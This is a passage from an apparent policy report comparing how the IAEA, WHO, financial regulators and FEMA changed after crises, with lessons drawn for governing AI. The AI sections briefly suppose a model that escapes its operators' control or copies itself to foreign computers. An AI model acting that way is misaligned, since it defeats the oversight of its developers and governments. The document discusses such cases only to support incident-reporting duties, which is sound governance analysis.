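Chernobyl probably changed the IAEA's everyday work more than its legal powers. Industrialised countries, which had rarely asked for expert reviews of their plants, began to request them. By the end of 1995 all but three of the member states with working power reactors had hosted one. Nuclear safety grew from about 8 per cent of the agency's technical assistance just after Three Mile Island to more than a quarter, a shift toward the graver risk that needed no treaty.

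### Iraq: from declared material to hidden activity

The IAEA had much stronger powers over the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept "safeguards", a system of reports and inspections covering all their nuclear material. The Board approved a model agreement for this in 1971. In practice, inspectors checked that declared material was still there and seldom looked for undeclared material. They routinely visited only agreed points inside declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments came to see this as confrontational. Before 1993 it had carried out only one, at the Romanian government's invitation.

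Iraq had accepted these safeguards and took advantage of the gaps. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council put the Director General in charge of verifying the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, in a resolution of 3 April 1991 that Mayhew (2023) describes. With far wider rights than usual, inspectors found that Iraq had been working on enriching uranium by several methods and on designing a bomb. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, list what the old rules had let it hide:

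- At the Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors had regularly visited three declared facilities while secret work went on in other buildings on the same site.
- Iraq could build a nuclear plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so several large plants near completion were not yet reportable.
- Making and testing parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, involved no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to report it.
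- Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at home, and the reporting rules did not cover material at that early stage of processing.

States had begun to discuss stronger safeguards by the treaty's 1990 review conference, but nobody had a finished text comparable to the guidelines on accidents. IAEA staff spent the next several years writing one, with legal studies and field trials.

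The IAEA started with what existing agreements allowed. In 1992 its Board decided that states should submit design information about new plants much earlier, and in 1993 it endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear equipment. The main effort, Programme 93+2, was named for its start that year and the two years left before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's next review conference. The first part consisted of measures the staff thought needed no new law. The most important, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, was to evaluate a country's nuclear programme as a whole rather than facility by facility. Inspectors also began to sample dust and other traces wherever they already had access, because such samples can reveal nuclear work hidden nearby.

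This first part was close to conversion, because the wording of the old mandate did not change. The 1971 model already gave the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In February 1995 the Director General asked the Board to confirm that safeguards were meant to verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2013) reproduces the passage. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if nothing is missing. Iraq had shown that checking correctness alone could miss an entire weapons programme.

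The second part needed states' consent. The staff submitted a draft in June 1996, a committee open to all members worked on it from July to the following April, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, including some manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may enter any building on a declared nuclear site. They can also ask to visit other places when they have a question about a state's information or find an inconsistency in it.

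States removed much from the proposals before agreeing on the protocol. The IAEA had suggested that states report both exports and imports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The protocol requires routine reports only of exports, without systematic checks, and it leaves out dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Among the nuclear-weapon states, the United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states that had no nuclear weapons. Adoption is voluntary. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had protocols, but Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico, each with more than one nuclear facility, did not.

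North Korea and South Africa also contributed to the change, along with Iraq. In 1992 the IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, though it had declared doing so only once. American satellite images showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. The agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, gave inspectors wide access and helped them learn how to check whether a declaration was complete. These cases kept the subject urgent through six years of talks, which a single shock might not have done.

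### Fukushima: plans without obligations

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. Japan later replaced its nuclear regulator, but the IAEA still had only advisory missions, recommended standards and a convention based on peer review.

Specific proposals came within three months. At a ministerial conference in Vienna in June, participants suggested that every country with nuclear power should have to accept IAEA reviews of its plants and regulators, and that the results should be published. Director General Yukiya Amano told the meeting that "business as usual is not an option", but most countries wanted any new safety rules to be voluntary, according to The Hindu's *Nuclear safety must be improved, says IAEA chief*.

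The ministers asked Amano for a plan, and his staff weakened it in successive drafts. Early versions included compulsory visits and a target of reviewing a tenth of the world's reactors, according to AFP's *UN atomic agency approves safety plan* (2011). Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reported that the third draft, written after comments from member states, stressed that the measures were voluntary. France wanted compulsory inspections. The United States, India, China and Pakistan insisted that responsibility lay with national authorities, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. Canada's representative predicted that people would see the plan as a "timid response". The Board approved it without a vote on 13 September. The plan covered twelve areas, from plant assessments to emergency preparedness, and placed no obligations on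 states.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the article of the Convention on Nuclear Safety that deals with design and construction. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and limit contamination beyond the site, and operators would have to upgrade old plants toward the same goals. In April 2014 a two-thirds majority of the parties sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, but the United States and Russia opposed it. Opponents argued that an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015).

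That argument had some merit, since even the original convention had taken two years to enter into force. But the drafters in 1986 had dealt with the same problem by requiring the consent of only three states for their notification convention to take effect, and by letting others apply it provisionally before they ratified. The opponents also had commercial reasons. Swissinfo noted that the United States generated the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors, and that the amendment would have forced operators to spend more on safety.

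On 9 February 2015 the conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus. It contains the main principles of the Swiss text as a political commitment, and the parties are to report at their review meetings on how they apply them. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said that without the support of the major nuclear countries "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn’t achieved". But in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own office, ENSI, he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide. Both views are defensible, because the declaration lets other countries ask at every review meeting what a government has done, but does not legally require that government to act.

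### Why the first two went further

What states had to give up explains part of the difference. A duty to report accidents demands almost nothing of a state until one happens, and it required no changes to reactors. The Swiss amendment could have required expensive work on old plants. When governments negotiated about plant safety itself after Chernobyl, they took eight years and settled for peer review. They were about as protective of their independence on that subject in 1994 as in 2015, so the different outcomes can't be explained simply by Chernobyl having made governments bolder than Fukushima did.

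The most powerful states also had different interests each time. In 1986 both superpowers could accept the notification convention once it let them choose whether to report weapons accidents. In the 1990s the United States led the effort to strengthen safeguards, and the new inspections applied mainly to other countries. Rosenthal and colleagues consider American leadership essential. They wrote for the US Department of Energy and may give Washington too much credit, but they also mention the persistence of the IAEA's Director General and Iraq's inability, after its defeat, to influence the talks. After Fukushima, the American and Russian nuclear industries would have borne the cost of stricter rules, and both governments worked against the amendment.

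Governments also agreed more about what had gone wrong at Chernobyl and in Iraq than at Fukushima. The Soviet Union had told nobody about the Chernobyl accident, so a duty to notify was an obvious remedy. The Soviet government did not fight this. Its experts spoke openly about most of the reactor's defects at a review meeting in August 1986, and its negotiator welcomed the compromise on the convention. Iraq had cheated and the inspectors had missed it, and no government on the Board had much reason to deny this. Fukushima was easier to treat as a local failure, because a country that had no tsunamis or trusted its own regulator could conclude that it did not need foreign inspectors.

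Having a proposal ready explains how quickly states agree on new duties better than it explains how strong those duties are. The drafters of 1986 needed less than four weeks because they already had the guidelines, whereas the Additional Protocol took six years because the IAEA had to work out most of it from scratch. But compulsory reviews were also easy to draft in 2011, since the IAEA had been sending voluntary missions for almost thirty years, and they failed because important states did not want them.

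### How much carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors can do much of their work by bookkeeping. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, inspectors measure it, and a shortfall suggests that some has gone elsewhere. AI models can't be tracked this way, because stealing a copy leaves nothing missing from the developer's computers. The specialised chips used to train models are easier to count, but counting them does not show what the models can do. In Iraq, bookkeeping failed once the important work took place outside declared facilities, and some of that work involved no nuclear material. Much AI research would be at least as hard to detect.

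By 1991 the IAEA also had trained inspectors, a treaty that most states had joined and a legal right to check all of a state's nuclear material. Its Board discussed stronger safeguards at almost every meeting for the next five years. Neither the network of AI institutes nor the UN's scientific panel has anything comparable, so an "IAEA for AI" would have to obtain from states a basic right of inspection, which the IAEA already had before the Additional Protocol extended it.

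Agreement about causes may be easier to reach than it seems if the question is narrow enough. The first international report on Chernobyl, in 1986, mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, the same group of experts gave more weight to defects in the reactor's design. This change did not weaken the notification convention, which depended only on the undisputed fact that the Soviet Union had stayed silent. Similarly, experts might disagree for years about why an AI system escaped its operators' control, while governments might agree within weeks that the developer or its government should have warned them.

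A duty to warn is therefore the treaty states could most plausibly agree on soon after an AI incident, especially if officials had already settled which incidents to report, to whom and with what information. It would be weaker than the nuclear version. Radiation that crosses a border can set off instruments in other countries, so a government that hides an accident risks being found out. A stolen model, or one that has copied itself to foreign computers, may give no such signal. States might also exempt military AI, as they did nuclear weapons, which would leave out some of the systems most relevant to catastrophic risk. Even if states kept their promise to warn, each government would still decide how thoroughly to test dangerous models before an incident.

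## Emergency authority and its limits: health and finance bodies

After the emergency had passed, states negotiated the texts that gave the IAEA its new duties. Other international bodies have taken on authority during a crisis and left the legal questions for later. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, did this in 2003, and governments then made many of its new powers permanent. After it declared another emergency in 2009, governments cut its authority back.

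### SARS: acting first and asking later

WHO's member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly, and a Director-General runs the staff. WHO's rules on epidemics, the International Health Regulations of 1969, let each government veto what WHO published about outbreaks on its territory. By the 1980s, the regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in November 2002, spread to 32 areas, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO Director-General, publicly criticised governments that withheld information. In April 2003 WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong province, and later extended such warnings to ten areas, including some in Canada and Taiwan. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019)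 points out that WHO had no legal authority to issue these warnings and did not consult the governments concerned. China objected fiercely and at first held back information about its outbreaks, as the 1969 rules allowed.

Kreuder-Sonnen calls this an "authority leap", in which an organisation suddenly widens its own discretion, interferes with the rights of those it governs, and justifies both by necessity. Barnett and Finnemore described something slower and less visible, such as the spread of the IMF's loan conditions. SARS is still fairly good evidence for their view that international staff can act independently, because no government seems to have authorised WHO's travel warnings and a powerful one openly opposed them. But the warnings affected only a few places, and all the other powerful states benefited from containing the disease at China's and Canada's expense. WHO might not have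 been able to defy the United States in the same way by warning travellers to avoid New York.

SARS stopped spreading between people within months. Talks on revising the 1969 rules had made little progress for years, but WHO could now cite the outbreak as an example of the danger its proposals were meant to address. The Assembly adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and they came into force two years later. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. WHO may also collect reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them. The Director-General, advised by an Emergency Committee of outside experts, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" even if the affected government objects, and can recommend how all countries should respond. The regulations gave WHO's warnings a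 legal basis, but its recommendations are not binding.

### Why some emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen calls the tendency of emergency powers to become permanent the "ratchet effect", and he gives several reasons why international bodies are prone to it. The most powerful states have usually supported or at least tolerated the emergency action, so they have little reason to undo it. Changing an organisation's rules often takes a very large majority, which makes a new power hard to remove. International law also develops partly through practice, so one tolerated breach can become the precedent for the next. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, add that emergency powers make it easier to treat further problems as security threats.

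The 2019 article finds a ratchet effect at WHO, the UN Security Council and the institutions that lent to governments in the euro crisis. Kreuder-Sonnen chose these cases to show that the effect occurs in very different organisations, and acknowledges that they cannot show when it occurs. He took up that question in a later book, which he summarises in E-IR's *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*. There he argues that a power lasts if its supporters can persuade others that it was proportionate. This is easier if people still see the threat as serious, the measures clearly worked, and they did not violate widely accepted rights.

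He tests this on two things the Security Council did after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered all states to pass certain laws against terrorism, including some that many states had declined to accept by treaty. It also imposed sanctions on individual suspects, who had no way to appeal. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers. The Council legislated again in 2004, although a sizeable number of states objected, and in 2014, when hardly any did. But it had to give suspects under sanctions more protection, especially after the EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the European measures carrying out the sanctions violated fundamental rights.

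Much the same powerful states supported both the sanctions and the Council's legislation, so their power does not explain why only the legislation survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is that the sanctions violated individuals' basic rights, while the legislation interfered only with the rights of states, and that fear of terrorism had faded by the time the dispute over sanctions peaked. A simpler possible explanation is that people on the sanctions lists could sue in European courts, whereas states that disliked the legislation had no comparable court.

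In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu, which turned out to be mild for most of those infected. Several European governments had ordered far more vaccine than they needed, and critics asked whether WHO's advisers, whose names it had kept secret, had ties to the manufacturers. WHO had gained some legal authority as a result of acting without it in 2003, but the backlash over swine flu led to several restrictions on that authority.

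People judge proportionality largely in hindsight, which is a problem for any body that warns of rare disasters. Suppose an AI institute announced that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer withdrew the model, and no attack followed. The warning might have prevented an attack, but critics could say there had never been any danger. An institute that warned of AI-assisted computer crime could usually point to victims. If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, emergency powers over ordinary harms should therefore be easier to keep than those over catastrophic risk, unless the catastrophe has already begun.

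### Ebola: authority without means

WHO had its new powers when Ebola broke out in West Africa, but it was slow to use them. Guinea confirmed the outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. More than 11,000 people died before the epidemic ended in 2016. The response also suffered because WHO had always been mainly an adviser to governments and had few people or supplies to send. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014), written during the epidemic, warned that thinking about such crises only in terms of emergency powers can be misleading.

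The Assembly responded in May 2016 by approving the Health Emergencies Programme, which put WHO's scattered emergency work under one head, with its own staff and budget. WHO was now supposed to run field operations as well as give advice. A contingency fund, set up the year before, was meant to let it send teams without waiting for donors. The Assembly had changed WHO's tasks and reporting lines immediately, but the money depended on voluntary gifts, and by the end of 2016 donors had given about a third of the fund's $100 million target.

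A new Ebola epidemic in 2026 gives some idea of what has improved. On 17 May, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an international emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to do so before convening the Emergency Committee. He had already consulted the two countries' health ministers, which distinguishes this case from 2003.

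Declaring the emergency quickly was not enough to contain the outbreak. By 24 November the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres. It names growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, but WHO's legal powers are of little use against armed groups.

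### COVID-19: two agreements and a withdrawal

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. It could ask China for information but could not send inspectors without permission. Governments were free to ignore its recommendations, and many did. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast Sweden's mostly voluntary measures with China's compulsory quarantines. Governments recorded more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million.

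Kreuder-Sonnen's theory applies less to this crisis, because WHO mostly stayed within its existing rules and so took few new powers that states could keep or cancel. States instead negotiated two sets of new rules.

The first was a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, which the Assembly adopted on 1 June 2024. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to support implementation. They also require each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations. They did not give WHO a right to inspect or punish countries. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July. WHO first considered using the new alert level in May 2026, for an Ebola outbreak, and decided that the outbreak did not meet the criteria.

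The second was the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It will bind the states that ratify it, but they cannot sign it until negotiators finish an annex on the hardest subject, which is how to exchange virus samples and genetic sequences for vaccines. Scientists need the samples or sequences to develop vaccines against a new virus, and the countries that supply them want a guaranteed share of the vaccines. Under the treaty, participating manufacturers are expected to offer WHO 20 per cent of what they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

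The Assembly was supposed to consider the annex in May 2026. Negotiators extended their talks in March and again on 1 May, when they asked for up to another year, according to WHO (2026). In November they aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The main dispute is over what a company must promise before it receives a pathogen or its genetic sequence. African countries have proposed that samples and data stay under national or regional control, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before they get access. One objection is that companies can often obtain sequences anyway. Pakistan's representative replied that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti,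 warned that ideological polarisation could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Some delegations saw no reason to rush in September, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

By then, the Ebola epidemic had been an international emergency for four months. It was the kind of deadly outbreak the treaty addresses, but it had not ended the deadlock, possibly because it did little to change what either side stood to gain or lose.

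WHO has lost its largest funder. President Trump ordered the American withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and his government declared it complete on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) justifies the decision on the grounds that WHO was slow to declare an emergency over COVID-19, repeated China's account despite signs that it was false, and failed to reform afterwards. These complaints could equally have supported giving WHO more power to check what governments report, but the administration had already rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations as a threat to American sovereignty.

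The United States provided over $1.2 billion, roughly 18 per cent of WHO's budget, in 2022–23, according to Polskie Radio. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reported that the country left owing $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and that WHO does not regard the withdrawal as complete until it pays. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed. WHO therefore has more legal authority than it had before COVID-19, but less money to exercise it.

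### Finance: a stronger forum that still cannot give orders

Existing national authorities handled the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks lent to banks that could not borrow elsewhere, and finance ministries guaranteed or rescued them. The main new international body was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which G20 leaders created in London in April 2009. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis.

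| | Financial Stability Forum, 1999 | Financial Stability Board, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The G7 and a few other financial centres, with international institutions | All G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission in addition |
| Tasks | Discuss weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate those who write standards | The same, and also monitor whether members apply the standards, review members' policies and prepare for failures of international banks |
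| Staff | A very small secretariat in Basel | A few dozen people in Basel, many on loan from national authorities |
| Power to bind states | None | None |

The wider membership of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) brought in China, India, Brazil and other emerging economies. Members promised to apply international standards and to let other members review how well they did so, but the FSB's charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The Board became a legal entity in 2013, as an association under Swiss law, which let it sign contracts but gave it no authority over governments.

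The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is best known for its annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. A bank that scores above a set threshold must hold more capital and accept closer supervision. The scoring leaves politicians little room to argue about a particular bank, but national regulators still have to impose the requirements, and the FSB could only criticise a regulator that refused.

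Financial bodies took emergency powers in the euro crisis. The EU treaties bar the European Central Bank from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. From 2010 the bank bought government bonds from investors instead, and in 2012 it promised to buy more if necessary. Together with the European Commission and the IMF, it also negotiated the terms of rescue loans to Greece, Portugal and Ireland, which included detailed changes to health care, education and labour law. The agreement on Greece's third loan, in 2015, gave the lenders a say over economic bills before parliament. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, much of this became permanent. Member states amended a treaty to allow a lasting rescue fund, and the EU's highest court upheld the fund in 2012.

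The lenders had power because the borrowers needed money, and the governments that provided it wanted strict conditions. The FSB had no loans to withhold, and no AI institute or international AI body controls anything that a government or developer needs as badly as Greece needed credit.

### Basel III and its postponements

In December 2010, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree on common standards, adopted Basel III, the main new rules for banks. The rules deal mainly with capital, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses without the bank failing to repay anyone. The most important measure is common equity, mostly shareholders' money, as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The minimum rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent, and a further buffer of 2.5 per cent brought the total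 to 7 per cent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion therefore needed $7 billion of common equity, up from $2 billion. If it used part of the buffer, it had to limit dividends and bonuses.

The committee began to soften other parts of the package within about two years. In January 2013 it relaxed a new rule requiring banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals. It allowed more kinds of assets to count and postponed full compliance from 2015 to 2019.

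A second set of rules, completed in December 2017, has had more trouble. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and a low estimate reduces the capital they need. Under the 2017 rules, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give, whatever its own models estimate. The committee delayed the start of the rules from 2022 to 2023 because of COVID-19.

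Few of the largest jurisdictions met even the later date. The EU applied most of the rules from January 2025 but postponed those on trading risk twice, to January 2027. Britain also delayed its start until then. American regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 19 per cent. After a long campaign by the banks, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a weaker version that would raise requirements by 9 per cent. Neither had become a final rule by the end of 2025. In November 2025 the American regulators also relaxed a separate limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital.

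The higher capital minimum of 2010 survived all this. The committee agreed on it while the crisis was recent, and banks had already raised much of the capital by the time political support weakened. The 2017 rules came almost ten years after the crisis, and banks had a strong interest in delaying them. Each regulator also had reason to wait for the others, because strict rules at home could put its banks at a disadvantage. An agreement on testing AI models would face the same difficulty if one country's developers had to delay releases while foreign competitors did not.

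### Did shared harm and agreed causes make the difference?

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success in finance partly to two conditions that they think were missing during COVID-19. All the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at the same time, which gave them similar interests. Regulators also understood how panic spread from bank to bank, so they could agree on a diagnosis. During the pandemic, governments argued over where the virus came from, distrusted one another's experts and looked for someone to blame. The US withdrawal from WHO fits this account well, since the US government justified it largely with complaints about China's conduct and WHO's response to it.

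Other evidence fits this theory less well. The financial crisis harmed countries very unequally. China's economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2009, and the largest Canadian and Australian banks did not fail. COVID-19 killed people in every major power and closed much of the world economy, so its harm was, if anything, more widely shared. SARS fits even less well. It affected a few places severely and most countries hardly at all, and China at first concealed information from WHO, yet states agreed on stronger regulations within two years.

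Experts and politicians also disagreed about what had caused the financial crisis. The US Congress set up a commission to investigate, and its members split in 2011. The six Democratic appointees blamed weak regulation and reckless banks, three Republicans stressed a global credit bubble, and a fourth blamed the government's housing policy. Regulators agreed on the narrower point that banks had held too little capital, and this was enough for them to agree on Basel III. States had similarly agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents while experts were still working out why the reactor at Chernobyl had exploded.

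The comparison also applies different standards to the two fields. Wilkinson and colleagues criticise the Pandemic Agreement because important parts of it are not binding, but neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can bind a state. COVID-19 has produced binding amendments that are already in force and a treaty that may follow. Banking standards have still had a large practical effect, because the regulators who agree on them can impose them on banks at home. WHO, by contrast, depends on health ministries that may have neither the money nor the political support to do what they have promised.

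Two other differences probably explain more. Most financial rules could work without transfers between countries, since each regulator raised the capital requirements of its own banks. The pandemic annex requires companies in rich countries to give up part of their vaccines, and poorer countries to give up samples that are their main source of leverage. The number of participants also differed. Wilkinson and colleagues note that wealthy economies dominated the bodies that wrote the financial rules and poorer countries had little influence. This was unfair to countries harmed by a crisis they did not cause, but it also left fewer governments able to block an agreement, whereas WHO's negotiators seek consensus among more than 190 governments.

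An AI agreement could resemble either case. A few governments oversee nearly all the leading developers, and after an incident they could agree on common tests and apply them at home, as bank regulators did. They would find it much harder to get wide agreement on a treaty that also governed who may use the most capable models and on what terms.

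## Redirection: US emergency management after the attacks of 2001

WHO and the bank regulators kept working on the same dangers, however their authority changed. A crisis can also shift a public body's attention from one danger to another. The clearest example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government spent far more on preparing for emergencies, yet FEMA became less able to respond to a very large hurricane. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people.

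### From civil defence to all hazards

*Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) traces a similar change in FEMA's predecessors during the Cold War. In 1948 the government's civil-defence planners wanted an organisation to deal with natural disasters as well as war. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Korean War changed their priorities. The civil-defence agency that opened in 1950 and its successors worked mainly on nuclear attack, although they still helped after floods and storms.

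President Carter created FEMA in 1979 out of the Pentagon's civil-defence agency and more than a hundred disaster programmes. Its first director under President Reagan, Louis Giuffrida, tried to make it a national-security agency. He commissioned a secret plan for FEMA to run the country under martial law in a national crisis. The Attorney General objected in 1984 to the powers FEMA would gain, and Giuffrida resigned the next year after a federal investigation into alleged fraud.

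In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew devastated an area south of Miami where about 250,000 people lived. Federal help was so slow that the county's emergency director asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" The study that Congress ordered, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), compared FEMA to "a patient in triage" that the President and Congress must either treat or let die. FEMA still devoted about 38 per cent of its staff and 27 per cent of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, to national-security emergencies. The Academy recommended shifting the emphasis to domestic disasters through an "all-hazards" approach.

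Under this approach, an agency prepares mainly for the tasks common to most emergencies, such as warning, evacuation and shelter. Terrorism remains part of the job, but natural disasters take up most of the time because they happen most often. James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, became director in 1993 and reorganised FEMA along these lines. Politicians who had wanted to abolish the agency later praised it. Roberts points out that Witt was also lucky, because no catastrophic disaster struck in his eight years.

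### What FEMA lost

Some of the decline began before the attacks. Joseph Allbaugh, who took over in 2001, told Congress that federal disaster aid might have become "an oversized entitlement program". The new administration ended Project Impact, Witt's programme to help communities reduce damage from future disasters. According to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, work on reducing such damage was already declining by the middle of 2001.

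There was also already a plan for reorganisation, because in March 2001 a commission on national security had proposed a homeland-security agency with FEMA as its core. After the attacks Congress created the much larger Department of Homeland Security out of 22 agencies, and FEMA joined it on 1 March 2003. Birkland argues that the attacks exposed failures in intelligence and immigration control, while emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well. The FBI and the CIA, which could do most to prevent another attack, stayed outside the department, but FEMA had fewer powerful supporters to keep it out.

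FEMA's director had led an independent agency, but now became an under secretary who reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security and had to ask the department for money. Michael Brown, who held the post from 2003, still had informal access to the White House. According to additional views printed with the Senate's report *Hurricane Katrina*, Brown said he had told the President and several senior aides that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe. If he did, the White House had been warned, and the loss of a direct reporting line mattered mainly because it left Brown with less power to fix the problem.

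The department then took away much of FEMA's preparedness work, meaning the planning, training, exercises and grants that come before a disaster. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House committee's report on Katrina, describes the dispute. President Bush had wanted to put all terrorism preparedness into FEMA, but Congress gave much of it to an office from the Justice Department with a background in law enforcement. In 2003 Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, proposed moving most grants for states and cities to that office too. Brown warned him that this could lead to "an ineffective and uncoordinated response". Ridge overruled him, and the grants moved in January 2004.

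Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that he would remove the rest. He argued that preparedness should cover preventing attacks as well as responding to them, and an association of fire chiefs supported him. His change took effect in October, so it could not have caused what went wrong in August.

FEMA also lost experienced people. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions all left after 2003. When Katrina struck, about 500 of roughly 2,500 posts were vacant, and eight of the ten regions had only acting directors. Many staff were reaching retirement age and might have left anyway, but FEMA's acting chief operating officer said the agency could not afford to replace people because of the money it had to pay the department.

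The best evidence that FEMA's actual capacity declined comes from the teams it sent to the worst disasters. In the chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* of its 2006 report, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found that each team had shrunk from between 125 and 175 members to about 25. The teams had trained more often just after the attacks, but money for their exercises ran out in 2004. That year the Department of Homeland Security also refused FEMA's request for $100 million to plan for catastrophes, and the next year it refused another $100 million for emergency housing plans and better response teams.

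How much money FEMA lost overall is less clear. Brown claimed that the department had taken $77.9 million from FEMA over three years, or 14.8 per cent of the agency's discretionary budget. The department's chief financial officer conceded $25 million. He attributed other transfers to the costs of setting up the department and to functions that had moved to other offices along with their funding. His explanation weakens the charge that the department raided FEMA's budget, but it confirms that the agency lost work and money.

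Roberts had reached a more hopeful conclusion a year before Katrina. The White House and FEMA's leaders had asked a team to redesign disaster response around terrorism and then dropped the idea, which he attributed to FEMA's good reputation for handling natural disasters. He was right that FEMA's mission survived, but the department moved much of the supporting work elsewhere.

### Where the new money went

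Congress's audit office measured the change in grants to "first responders", such as police, fire and ambulance services. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) separated programmes meant mainly for terrorism from those meant for all hazards:

| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants | All-hazards grants | Total | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $130 million | $103 million | $233 million | 56% |
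| 2005 | $2,385 million | $960 million | $3,345 million | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | $2,640 million | $720 million | $3,360 million | 79% |

Terrorism grants already made up more than half of the funding in 2001. Over the next four years, they grew about eighteenfold and the older all-hazards grants about ninefold, so the all-hazards share fell. In 2005, however, three-quarters of the all-hazards money went to fire departments, and only $180 million went to the main programme for state emergency planning. The 2006 budget, proposed before Katrina, would have cut all-hazards grants by a quarter while slightly increasing total grant funding.

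Grants for terrorism preparedness could still help in a hurricane. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted first responders to have were useful in any kind of emergency. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks, and hurricanes can't be prevented. Department officials pointed out that grants in 2004 had bought more than $1 billion worth of equipment with more than one use, most of it for communications.

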